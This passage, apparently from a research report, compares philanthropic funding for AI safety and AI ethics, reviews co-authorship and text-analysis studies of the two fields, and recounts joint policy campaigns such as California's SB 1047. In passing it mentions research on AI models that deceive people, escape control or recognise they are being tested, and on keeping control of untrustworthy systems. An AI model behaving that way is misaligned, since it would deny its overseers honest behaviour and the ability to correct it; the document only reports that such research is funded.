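By the stricter rule, the 2024 track did more for AI ethics. It directed $365,000 to Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies inequality, $258,000 to the British legal charity JUSTICE, $163,000 to a University of Rhode Island lab that works on fairness in machine learning, and $5,000 to Foxglove, which brings legal cases against technology companies and governments. Together they received 35 percent of the fairness recommenders' money that year, or about half if Brown University's AI Governance Lab is included. Two of the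 three fairness recommenders in 2024 were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between 2024 and 2025 is due to a change of recommenders.

The four ethics recipients of 2024 and Wang's lab in 2025 received no money through any other track or the synthetic recommender, so the fairness track probably produced grants that Tallinn's round would not otherwise have made. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024. He felt most confident about a project when someone trustworthy worked on it or vouched for it, or when it had an impressive achievement that was easy to verify, and he admitted that this favored insiders. A fairness researcher with few friends in AI safety would do badly in such a process unless some of the recommenders knew fairness research.

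The two sides' choices overlapped mostly on other kinds of work. Of the fairness recommenders' 21 recipients, 18 also received money from another track or the synthetic recommender, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and FAR AI, a safety research group. Much of the money for these two was conditional. All but $60,000 of the Centre for the Governance of AI's award was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add 25 cents to each dollar from other donors. To collect the full match, the center had to raise almost $2.8 million by the end of September 2026, a condition that Wang's grant did not have.

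Recommenders showed little sign of open hostility. They can publicly disendorse a recommendation, and in 2025 they did so for only two recipients, Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, neither of which the fairness track had supported. Nobody disendorsed the recommendations for Wang's lab or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But people who strongly object to Tallinn's priorities are unlikely to accept his invitation.

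### Why the total fell below the estimate

The fund reported that the fairness recommenders had directed less money than it expected but did not say why. There might have been too few suitable applicants, the recommenders might have rated most applicants poorly, or Tallinn might have deferred to the recommenders less than he had planned.

Some evidence suggests a shortage of applicants. Mowshowitz found few applications with strong freedom arguments in 2024, and the fairness recommenders may have had the same trouble. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* (2025) invited faculty to propose projects that would make advanced AI serve fairness and freedom, but listed a limit of one application per institution. If other universities applied the same limit, it would have kept out many academics, who do much of the work in AI ethics. The fund's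 rules for 2026 explicitly let several labs at one university apply.

However, the fairness recommenders seem to have had too little money to fund all the applicants they liked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes a simulation of the round with a larger budget. Cornell would have received another $60,000 if Tallinn had added $5 million, and $130,000 if he had added $15 million. Since only fairness recommenders had supported Wang's lab, they were probably the ones who still saw good uses for more money there. Low deference is therefore the most likely explanation, though the fund did not publish Tallinn's estimates, and the simulation does not identify who would have directed the extra money.

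Tallinn's low deference means that the estimate of $2 million to $4 million was not a protected budget for fairness. It does not necessarily mean that he disliked work on fairness. He had far more money to give than the fund had forecast, and he may have found the other recommenders' choices more valuable for his main goal of preventing catastrophe.

In the same simulation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence would have received $360,000 of an extra $5 million, more than all but two other organizations. It does not appear among the published recommendations, but at least one recommender must have thought well of it.

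The fund kept the fairness track for 2026, with three recommenders, the same four aims and the same estimated funding of $2 million to $4 million, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. It planned to announce the recommendations in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. Only applicants to those rounds could compete for that money, but the fairness track still has no such restriction.

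## How much money each side receives, and which organisations are paid by both

AI safety now gets much more philanthropic money than AI ethics on any plausible count, but the ratio varies between about 5 to 1 and 25 to 1 depending on what is included. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, committed about ten times as much in 2025 as Tallinn's round that year. Of ten organizations that seemed likely to have donors on both sides, only EleutherAI, a small nonprofit laboratory, has a confirmed direct grant from each.

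### What the safety funders spend

Coefficient Giving's commitments for AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of this money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts Good Ventures' expected share at about $1 billion for 2026, with additional money coming from dozens of other donors.

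Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, more than 40 times what DAIR started with, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Its published running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that pace, it would direct about $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse and in cooperation between AI systems, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026, though some of that may go to its other causes, such as animal welfare.

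| Funder | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $485 million | $1.75 billion |

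The figures in the 2026 column are forecasts, and the last four are rough. The OpenAI Foundation's figure, for example, is a guess based on the grants it was preparing by the middle of the year. Some money may also be counted twice, because these funders advise each other's donors and sometimes pay for the same programs.

### Setting the two sides side by side

The best single figure for the public-interest foundations is Humanity AI's $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The $200 million that the ten foundations pledged in 2023 cannot simply be added to this, because the pledge has no stated period and may cover some of the same grants.

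The $100 million leaves out a lot of ethics funding, because foundations also pay for this work from their civil rights, labor and journalism budgets, where it is hard to identify. But not everything funded under the Humanity AI name is AI ethics. Of the first $8 million from its pooled fund, $5.5 million clearly went to AI ethics. If the same share held for the whole pledge, ethics would get about $69 million a year.

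A broad definition of ethics would count anything meant to make AI serve the public. It would include all of McGovern's grants, which averaged $72 million a year from 2023 to 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million fund for community nonprofits. Including these brings the yearly total to $222 million, although much of it pays for uses of AI rather than protection from its harms.

| What is counted | Safety | Ethics | Ratio |
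|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments in 2025, Humanity AI's yearly pledge | $485 million | $100 million | 5 to 1 |
| Expected safety funding in 2026, Humanity AI's yearly pledge | $1.75 billion | $100 million | 17.5 to 1 |
| The same, with a narrow definition of ethics | $1.75 billion | $69 million | 25 to 1 |
| The same, with a broad definition of ethics | $1.75 billion | $222 million | 8 to 1 |
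| Coefficient Giving alone in 2026, with grants spread over two years | $500 million | $100 million | 5 to 1 |

The last row adjusts for a difference in how grants are counted. Coefficient Giving counts the full amount when it commits the money, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants add about $138 million to a single year's commitments but fund only about $58 million of work a year. Humanity AI's pledge is already spread over five years, so comparing the two directly overstates safety funding. The adjustment assumes that grants last two years on average, which is a guess.

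The definition of safety affects the totals less. Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Including it would raise the 2026 total by less than a tenth. A broader count of Coefficient Giving's public grants on AI and other catastrophic risks gives about $400 million for 2025 instead of $351 million.

Counting only grants with named recipients widens the gap again. In Humanity AI's first year, its founders named recipients for about $18 million, with $8 million coming from the pool and $10 million from MacArthur. Coefficient Giving committed almost 20 times as much in August. This comparison is unfair to the foundations because most have not published a list of the grants they count toward the pledge. Outsiders cannot compare the money actually paid in 2026 until the tax returns come out, mostly in 2027.

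Safety receives more money than ethics, but this does not show that safety took money from ethics. The public-interest foundations made their largest joint pledge while safety funding was growing fastest. The imbalance probably does draw researchers toward safety. A computer scientist who could study either bias or deception in language models has far more places to apply for funding to study deception, and a project that combines the two will usually have to satisfy a safety funder's rules.

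Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, limits what it can fund, and that it expects to keep turning down good proposals. An unusual project that crosses fields takes longer to assess, so it may not be funded even when there is plenty of money. But a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, so one interested grantmaker could get such a project funded. None of the grants Coefficient Giving highlights is for work on discrimination or surveillance. Epoch AI's new programs on the economics of AI come closest to the concerns of AI ethics.

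The funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics could grow much wider. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. It covers every cause, so nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Ford and Omidyar Network would also gain from an Anthropic listing, through the shares they bought from FTX, but on a far smaller scale.

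### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of the Gates Foundation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of this must have been the $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), which paid for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

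These grants came from the first People-First AI Fund, worth $50 million. A second fund of the same size followed in October 2026, with unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits that provide community services, run arts programs or publish local news. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), one recipient, JustFix in New York, is exploring AI tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction, and another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, wants to make its concert archive searchable.

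Most of the work People-First funds is not AI ethics, though the fund can look like the ethics half of the foundation's giving. JustFix uses AI to protect tenants from landlords, and a searchable jazz archive has nothing to do with discrimination or accountability. Recipients may choose any company's products or none, which counters the suspicion that the grants are marketing for ChatGPT. It does not address an objection that Lucy Bernholz, a philanthropy scholar at Stanford, raised before the fund existed. She argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) that foundations should put safety testing ahead of helping nonprofits adopt AI.

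The foundation's safety money comes from a different program, AI Resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The program's head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in 2026 that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. That is already more than the two People-First funds combined.

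The work on young people is the part of this program most relevant to integrating AI ethics and safety. It will pay for independent research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development, which is a present social harm. The same program will also fund research on models that deceive people or escape their control. Zaremba gives no breakdown of the $130 million, so it is unclear whether ethics and safety share one budget. If each of the four areas has its own allocation and reviewers, the child psychologists and the alignment researchers will never compete or meet. Research on jobs, another concern of AI ethics, has a separate program.

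The OpenAI Foundation mostly keeps the two sides in separate programs, AI Resilience and Civil Society and Philanthropy, which have different heads. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the board's chair, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for all its programs, including medical research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December 2026 the foundation had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its longer-term pledge is $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases, with no deadline and no stated division between the two.

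All this money depends on the value of OpenAI, whose products the grantees may need to criticize. For example, a researcher who finds that ChatGPT harms teenagers would be reporting bad news about the main asset of the foundation that funded the study.

### Organizations with donors on both sides

An organisation funded by both sides is better evidence of integration than a donor that funds both. McGovern can fund the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Safety Fund for years without the staff of either hearing about the other. A nonprofit with a dozen employees and funding from both sides has a single director, and it has to decide what its staff will work on and explain that work to both kinds of donor.

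The larger an organisation is, the weaker the evidence that funding from both sides provides of a link between the two fields. Carnegie Mellon University has received money from Omidyar Network for a forum on open AI, and Schmidt Sciences funds safety research by Zico Kolter, a professor at the university. This funding doesn't show that the university has brought the two fields together.

The table covers ten smaller organizations that seemed likely to have donors on both sides. "Not confirmed" doesn't mean there was no grant, since donors publish their grant lists late or in part.

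| Organization | Safety funders | Public-interest foundations |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Open Philanthropy, amount not given | Omidyar Network, $250,000 |
| SecureBio | Tallinn, $754,000; AI Safety Fund | McGovern and Packard, through the AI Safety Fund only |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Not confirmed | McGovern, $1.2 million; Omidyar Network, $150,000 |
| Encode | Tallinn, $516,000 | Not confirmed |
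| Center for Humane Technology | Tallinn, $468,000 | Not confirmed |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Tallinn, $783,000 | Not confirmed |
| The Future Society | Tallinn, $336,000 | Not confirmed |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Future of Life Institute, amount not given | Not confirmed |
| Partnership on AI | Not confirmed | Omidyar Network, $406,000; Humanity AI, $500,000 |
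| Center for Democracy and Technology | Not confirmed | Humanity AI, $500,000 |

Tallinn's figures are the 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $200,000 of Tarbell's figure was a pledge to match other donations. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, is an obvious candidate for an eleventh organisation, but it is not included. Schmidt Sciences has supported Bengio's safety research, but he also runs LawZero, so it is unclear which institution the support should be credited to.

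A list of donors can mislead readers about the work an organisation does. SecureBio has received money from Tallinn and, through the pooled AI Safety Fund, from two public-interest foundations, McGovern and Packard, but its project for the fund, on the dangers of AI agents, is ordinary safety work. It has donors from both sides because the foundations began funding safety, not because SecureBio took up ethics work. The same is true of Packard's grants for the Safe AI Forum.

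Some AI safety money has also gone towards ethics concerns. The *2025 Grants* of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose mission covers both fields, a grant to investigate the relationship between Big Tech and governments, and another for a project to protect family interests as AI develops. These subjects are much closer to the critics' concerns than loss of control is, although FLI chose them itself. FLI does not give the amounts.

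### What the money paid for at two of them

EleutherAI's donors include Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, as well as the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. The laboratory began after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 without the source code, and a group of volunteers and researchers built an open alternative. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the Chronicle that people who worry about a model's biases and social impacts should not have to ask its developer which studies they may do. EleutherAI became a nonprofit in early 2023 and has mostly stopped trying to build the largest open models. It now studies how AI systems make decisions, maintains widely used training data and works on policy.

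Research on how models make decisions could interest both donors. The same methods might help show whether a model treats a dialect as a sign of low intelligence and whether it recognizes that it is being tested. A single team doing this research with money from both sides would meet the strictest standard, integration at the project level.

EleutherAI may well be such a case, but the grants don't prove it. Omidyar Network's $250,000 was for general operating support, so it could have gone to policy work or training data instead of safety research. Omidyar Network also wants more competition with the dominant companies, and may have backed an open laboratory for that reason, without any interest in the safety research. The grant was significant for EleutherAI, at more than 8 percent of a year's budget of under $3 million, but tiny compared with what Coefficient Giving now spends.

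The grants to the Institute for Security and Technology have much clearer purposes, and they funded separate projects. Omidyar Network paid for the project on generative AI and social identity, and McGovern paid for the work on the risks of open-source AI and large language models. Neither donor asked the two projects to produce anything together. Both donors are public-interest foundations, so the institute does both ethics and safety work without a confirmed grant from a safety funder.

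### Why general support is hard to read

Tallinn's grants to Encode, the Center for Humane Technology, Tarbell and The Future Society were all for general support, so outsiders can't see what the money was spent on.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $600,000 a year on audits for racial bias and $400,000 on tests of AI agents. A civil-rights foundation and a safety donor each give it $500,000 with no conditions. Neither donor can be matched to just one kind of work, because even if the foundation's whole grant went to the audits, they would still need $100,000 from the safety donor. If the safety donor left, the director could drop the tests, cut the audits or shrink both. Restricting the grants would only slightly clarify who funds what, because a donation for the audits frees other money for the tests.

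Encode illustrates the difficulty. Young activists started it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, a standard subject of AI ethics. It has since taken up frontier AI as well. Evaluators recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, all but $12,000 of it from the freedom track. The freedom track's evaluators may have valued its work on civil liberties, its work on catastrophic risk or its staff, and the grant does not commit Encode to either kind of work.

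Partnership on AI (2026) similarly describes its $500,000 Humanity AI grant by naming three questions it is working on: how workers can share in the gains from AI, how people can tell what is real, and how to assess new technologies such as AI agents early enough to take precautions. The third could easily include AI safety. Partnership on AI does not say how much of the grant will go to each question.

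General support is probably also the most useful kind of grant for joint work. A director with unrestricted money can put a fairness researcher and a safety researcher on the same problem without asking either donor, while a grant tied to one field gives staff a reason to stay within it. Checking whether this happened requires looking at what the grantees produced and who worked on it together.

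## Studies of who publishes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom in AI ethics and AI safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how authors in each field write about the other. Both studies found a wide gap between the fields, although the headline figure for co-authorship overstates how separate the researchers are. Neither study recorded who funded the research, so the results cannot show whether shared funders have narrowed the gap.

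### Labeling papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference series between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the series cover machine learning or language technology in general. The other three are FAccT and AIES, which specialize in ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". They then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

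The keywords alone were a poor filter. In a test on 225 papers, they caught 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The language model did much better, agreeing with each of two human annotators on more than 90 percent of 120 decisions. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.925 between the annotators. This seems to be ordinary percentage agreement, because 0.925 is exactly 111 divided by 120.

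The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are for safety, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are labeled safety, papers that score 0 are labeled ethics, and the rest are labeled mixed. An author's score combines the scores of all their papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
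|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (47%) | 7,264 (35%) | 3,792 (18%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

These labels are based on vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to subject matter. The safety list includes "explainability" and "validation", for example, so a study of whether banks give rejected borrowers a useful explanation could count as partly safety research.

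### Homophily and distance

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that connect two people with the same label.

Suppose Kofi, Lena and Mara work on safety, and Noor and Omar work on ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Noor has written one paper with Omar and another with Mara. Four of the five links are within a field, so overall homophily is 80 percent. For safety it is 75 percent, because three of the four links that involve a safety researcher are within safety. For ethics it is 50 percent, because one of the two links that involve an ethics researcher is within ethics. Both figures are below 80 percent because both fields' totals include the link between Mara and Noor.

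Some of this would happen by chance. If we kept the five links but assigned the three safety labels and two ethics labels at random, on average 40 percent of the links would connect people with the same label. Roytburg and Miller ran the same kind of test by shuffling the labels in their network 1,000 times.

That network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Homophily was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, all well above chance. The published percentages imply that roughly half of the links would stay within a field even if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, so the baseline for the overall figure is about 50 percent.

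They also measured distance in steps from co-author to co-author. If Kofi has written with Mara, Mara with Noor, and Noor with Omar, then Kofi is three steps from Omar. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

| Share of pairs within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
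|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher than a given ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair is no longer statistically significant. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered among many small groups, so their distance from safety researchers partly reflects their distance from researchers in general.

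### How insular the fields really are

Roytburg and Miller describe the two fields as deeply insular and the connections between them as fragile. Their figures support a weaker conclusion.

Just over half of the authors in the network are mixed, but the homophily figures seem to have no separate category for them. If every link is within safety, within ethics or between the two, then 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics imply exactly 83.1 percent overall, which is the published figure. The figures for the other networks tested also fit. The researchers therefore probably assigned each mixed author to one side, though they do not describe doing so.

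When two people write a paper together, its keywords count toward both of their scores, so an author with only safety keywords can never have a co-author with only ethics keywords. The study therefore cannot simply have dropped authors with both kinds of keywords, because no links between the fields would have remained. The claim that four fifths of collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" seems to be wrong, as many of these people have worked on both.

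Shared papers also raise homophily. If two authors have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper is half of each author's record, so they are more likely to get the same label. Shuffling the authors' labels does not correct for this. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

A second network links papers that share an author, which avoids this problem because each paper has its own keywords. Homophily in this network was lower, at 71.2 percent, again compared with about half by chance. More than half of the links involving a safety paper connected it to an ethics paper, compared with about three quarters if links were random.

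The evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile is weaker still. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the share is still 52.9 percent when field labels are assigned at random. For the top 5 percent, the shares are 88.1 percent and 86.4 percent, respectively. A few prolific researchers connect the whole network, whichever field they belong to.

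The researchers stress that the top 1 percent's share fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It also fell to zero in both randomized networks, probably because the removal took out all 46 people in the top 1 percent. Homophily rose to 90.7 percent after they removed 400 authors, which is better evidence that go-betweens matter because it suggests that prolific people work across the fields more than others do.

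The choice of venues could bias the results in the other direction. The sample excludes preprints and company reports, and a lot of safety research appears only there. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety papers, warns that including only peer-reviewed work leaves out a significant part of the field. The sample may therefore miss many staff of the independent safety groups that Tallinn and Coefficient Giving fund, and these staff could be more cut off from AI ethics than academics who publish at large conferences.

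### How authors write about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who helped recommend grants for Tallinn's fairness track, studied the texts of papers rather than the teams that wrote them. They posted their study in March 2026 and revised it that October. The 3,555 papers they studied include work from AI companies and independent safety groups as well as peer-reviewed research, so they cover some of what the conference study misses.

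A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement with the other field and for integration of the two. A paper that never discusses the other field scores 1 for engagement, and one that makes it the central topic scores 4. A paper that stays within one field's way of thinking scores 1 for integration, and one that builds a method or proposal to serve both fields scores 4. Borrowing a technique does not count as engagement. A fairness researcher's paper on how to align language models still scores 1 for engagement unless it discusses AI safety as a field.

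| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | – | – | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The split for coexistence papers follows from percentages elsewhere in the study. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, which fits the public quarrel of 2023. Critics in AI ethics believed that AI safety was taking resources from them, while safety researchers had less reason to write against fairness research. Safety researchers wrote most of the bridging papers.

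Most papers can be disengaged (95.4 percent) even though 51 percent of authors are mixed. Someone who publishes one paper on toxic language and another on jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) has worked in both fields without discussing either field's views. Even in the disengaged safety papers, 28 percent of topics came from the AI ethics list.

The name "compartmentalized coexistence" is misleading because it describes communities with separate agendas, while the 72 papers in this group scored high on integration. The imagined study of whether a weapons filter also blocks harmless questions in a minority dialect could end up here if it connected the two fields' concerns but did not discuss relations between the fields. Yet a funder of both might hope to produce just such a study. Coexistence and bridging papers together are probably a better measure of integration, and they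 make up 3.7 percent of the total.

The scores are weak evidence about groups this small. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons, but their judgments were no longer independent. If 1 percent of the disengaged papers were misclassified, that would be 34 papers, more than the entire radical confrontation group.

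They do not report the four modes by year. The only trend they report is in the similarity of the texts, which they measured by using software to represent each paper's meaning as a list of numbers. Papers from the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved toward the average ethics paper. This might be a sign of convergence, but the researchers point out that AI writing tools may also be making everyone's prose more uniform, and that both fields have turned to studying the same language models.

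The sample also leaves out work labeled "sociotechnical AI safety", which applies social science to safety problems. This is one of the areas where the two fields are most likely to collaborate, so the true share of joint work may be higher. The sample also excludes posts on social media and LessWrong, where people are often ruder than in research papers.

### Problems that both fields study

The 163 papers outside the disengagement category show little disagreement about particular dangers and remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded the authors' position on each one they discussed. The authors endorsed it in 71 percent of cases, endorsed it with qualifications in 26 percent, and rejected it in only 1.4 percent. Their arguments about the other field were often over how to describe catastrophic risk and how much priority to give it.

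About three quarters of these papers, from both fields, deal with what tests of AI systems can prove. Ethics researchers complain that benchmark developers often don't define what they are measuring, and safety researchers have found that a supposed lie detector for language models may only be detecting the word "not". Joint work on what makes a test valid looks like the easiest project to fund, since Schmidt Sciences already pays for separate work on this in both fields.

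Some of the other shared problems have attracted very little joint work. Only six papers deal with the safety of many AI systems acting together. The $10 million call on multi-agent safety could add to these, but it excludes inequality between people with strong and weak agents, where ethics researchers might have most to contribute. Public oversight of AI companies comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but in only one of the 21 from AI ethics, even though accountability is a central concern of AI ethics.

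Joint technical work is also scarcer than joint commentary. Papers that engage with the other field mention discrimination as a risk more often than other papers do, but they are less likely to offer a method for making systems fairer (18 to 25 percent do, compared with 30 percent of other papers). The individual differences are not statistically significant, though the pattern is similar for transparency. If the pattern is real, a grant for a shared experiment would fill a bigger gap than another conference on common ground.

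### What a study of funding would need

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate funding streams, but they did not measure them. To test whether cross-funding brings researchers together, someone would have to record each paper's funders, map the co-authorship network year by year, and compare grantees with similar people who did not get a grant. No such study of AI ethics and AI safety seems to exist.

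The closest study is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025). It used the acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from 10 AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and sorted more than 78,000 funders' names to find the companies. Papers with industry funding cited other industry-funded papers slightly more than papers with other funding. But the study covered citations rather than collaboration, and it put philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy in the same category as governments.

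Acknowledgments are also an incomplete record of funding. Gnewuch and colleagues found no funder for 53 percent of machine-learning papers, which could mean that nobody funded the work or that nobody recorded the funding. A researcher with money from the AI Safety Fund might thank the fund but not Packard, and an employee of a nonprofit that receives general support might thank no one. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the ethics conference, one respondent wanted stricter rules for disclosing who funded a submission.

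Looking up each author's finances would fill some of these gaps. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) did this for 17 position papers on AI's social impact in Nature and Science, and found that 10 had at least one author with past or present financial ties to a large technology company. This method finds funding that authors do not mention, but it also counts a consulting fee paid years before the paper.

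Mapping each year separately would show changes that pooled figures can hide. The co-authorship study covers 510 papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, and almost half of its papers are from 2024 or 2025. Homophily of 83 percent over the whole period could reflect a fall from 88 to 78 percent after 2023, or an equal rise. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so other researchers could check for such a change.

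It may be too early to judge the newest grants, even with yearly figures. *Interdisciplinary Research Collaborations* (2013), an evaluation of a program for teams from different disciplines, found that the benefit of funding became clear only after about three years. AI researchers publish faster than most, but many of the grants for AI safety and AI ethics date from 2025 or 2026.

Researchers need the comparison group because some people would have worked together without funding. *Output and citation impact of interdisciplinary networks* (2013) reports that 6 of 17 teams whose applications failed still published together. Funders may also favor people who already work across fields. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021) compared matched pairs of researchers and found that those who worked across disciplines won more and larger grants than specialists.

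Rejected applicants who came close to winning would make the best comparison group. The Alignment Project, for example, shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund. Suppose the share of papers with co-authors from both fields rose from 6 to 10 percent among the winners and from 6 to 9 percent among the shortlisted applicants who were rejected. The grants could then account for only one percentage point of the winners' four-point rise. *Integration vs segregation* (2024) offers a model for the yearly part of the work, since it tracks funded and unfunded research on infectious diseases as two networks that change over time.

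The number of such papers would still be small. If 100 fellows each published four papers a year, and 3.7 percent of those papers integrated the two fields, that would be about 15 papers a year. If a program doubled that number, the increase would probably be noticeable within a year or two, but a rise from 15 to 19 could easily be due to chance.

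## Joint campaigns, continuing disputes and what funders and grantees say

In 2023 several leading figures in AI ethics denounced the Future of Life Institute (FLI) over its pause letter. By September 2026 FLI was on the steering committee of a new coalition with Omidyar Network, whose AI grants had gone mostly to ethics, labor and competition. Unions, consumer groups and bereaved parents have also joined FLI's campaigns. Most of the best-known research organizations in AI ethics have not, even those that Omidyar Network funds. When people from the two communities did work together, it was more because they had common opponents than because they shared donors.

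### California's safety bills

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and to be able to shut a model down. The bill had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode, which began by opposing the use of algorithmic risk assessments in courts; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against poverty and monopoly. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it.

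OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and some public-interest technologists also had doubts. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that August with concerns about its effect on open-source AI. EleutherAI had received grants from both sides, but this evidently did not make it an ally of the bill's sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode was again a sponsor, as was the Economic Security Project's California branch.

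It is hard to find out who paid for either campaign. American law effectively stops private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, so advocates usually promote bills through separate organizations, often with "Action" in their names, which need not disclose their donors. Open Philanthropy had given generously to the Center for AI Safety, and Tallinn's evaluators recommended a grant to Encode in 2025, but neither fact is evidence of the budget for a bill. The three sponsors probably did not need a shared donor to find each other, because they were working together in 2024, more than a year before Humanity AI existed and when Packard and McGovern had only just begun to fund AI safety.

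### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. People in AI safety stood to lose SB 53, then before the California legislature, and civil-rights groups laws such as Colorado's, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions like hiring and lending. Both groups opposed the ban, which they could do without agreeing on which harms matter most. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after what AI Now Institute called a public outcry.

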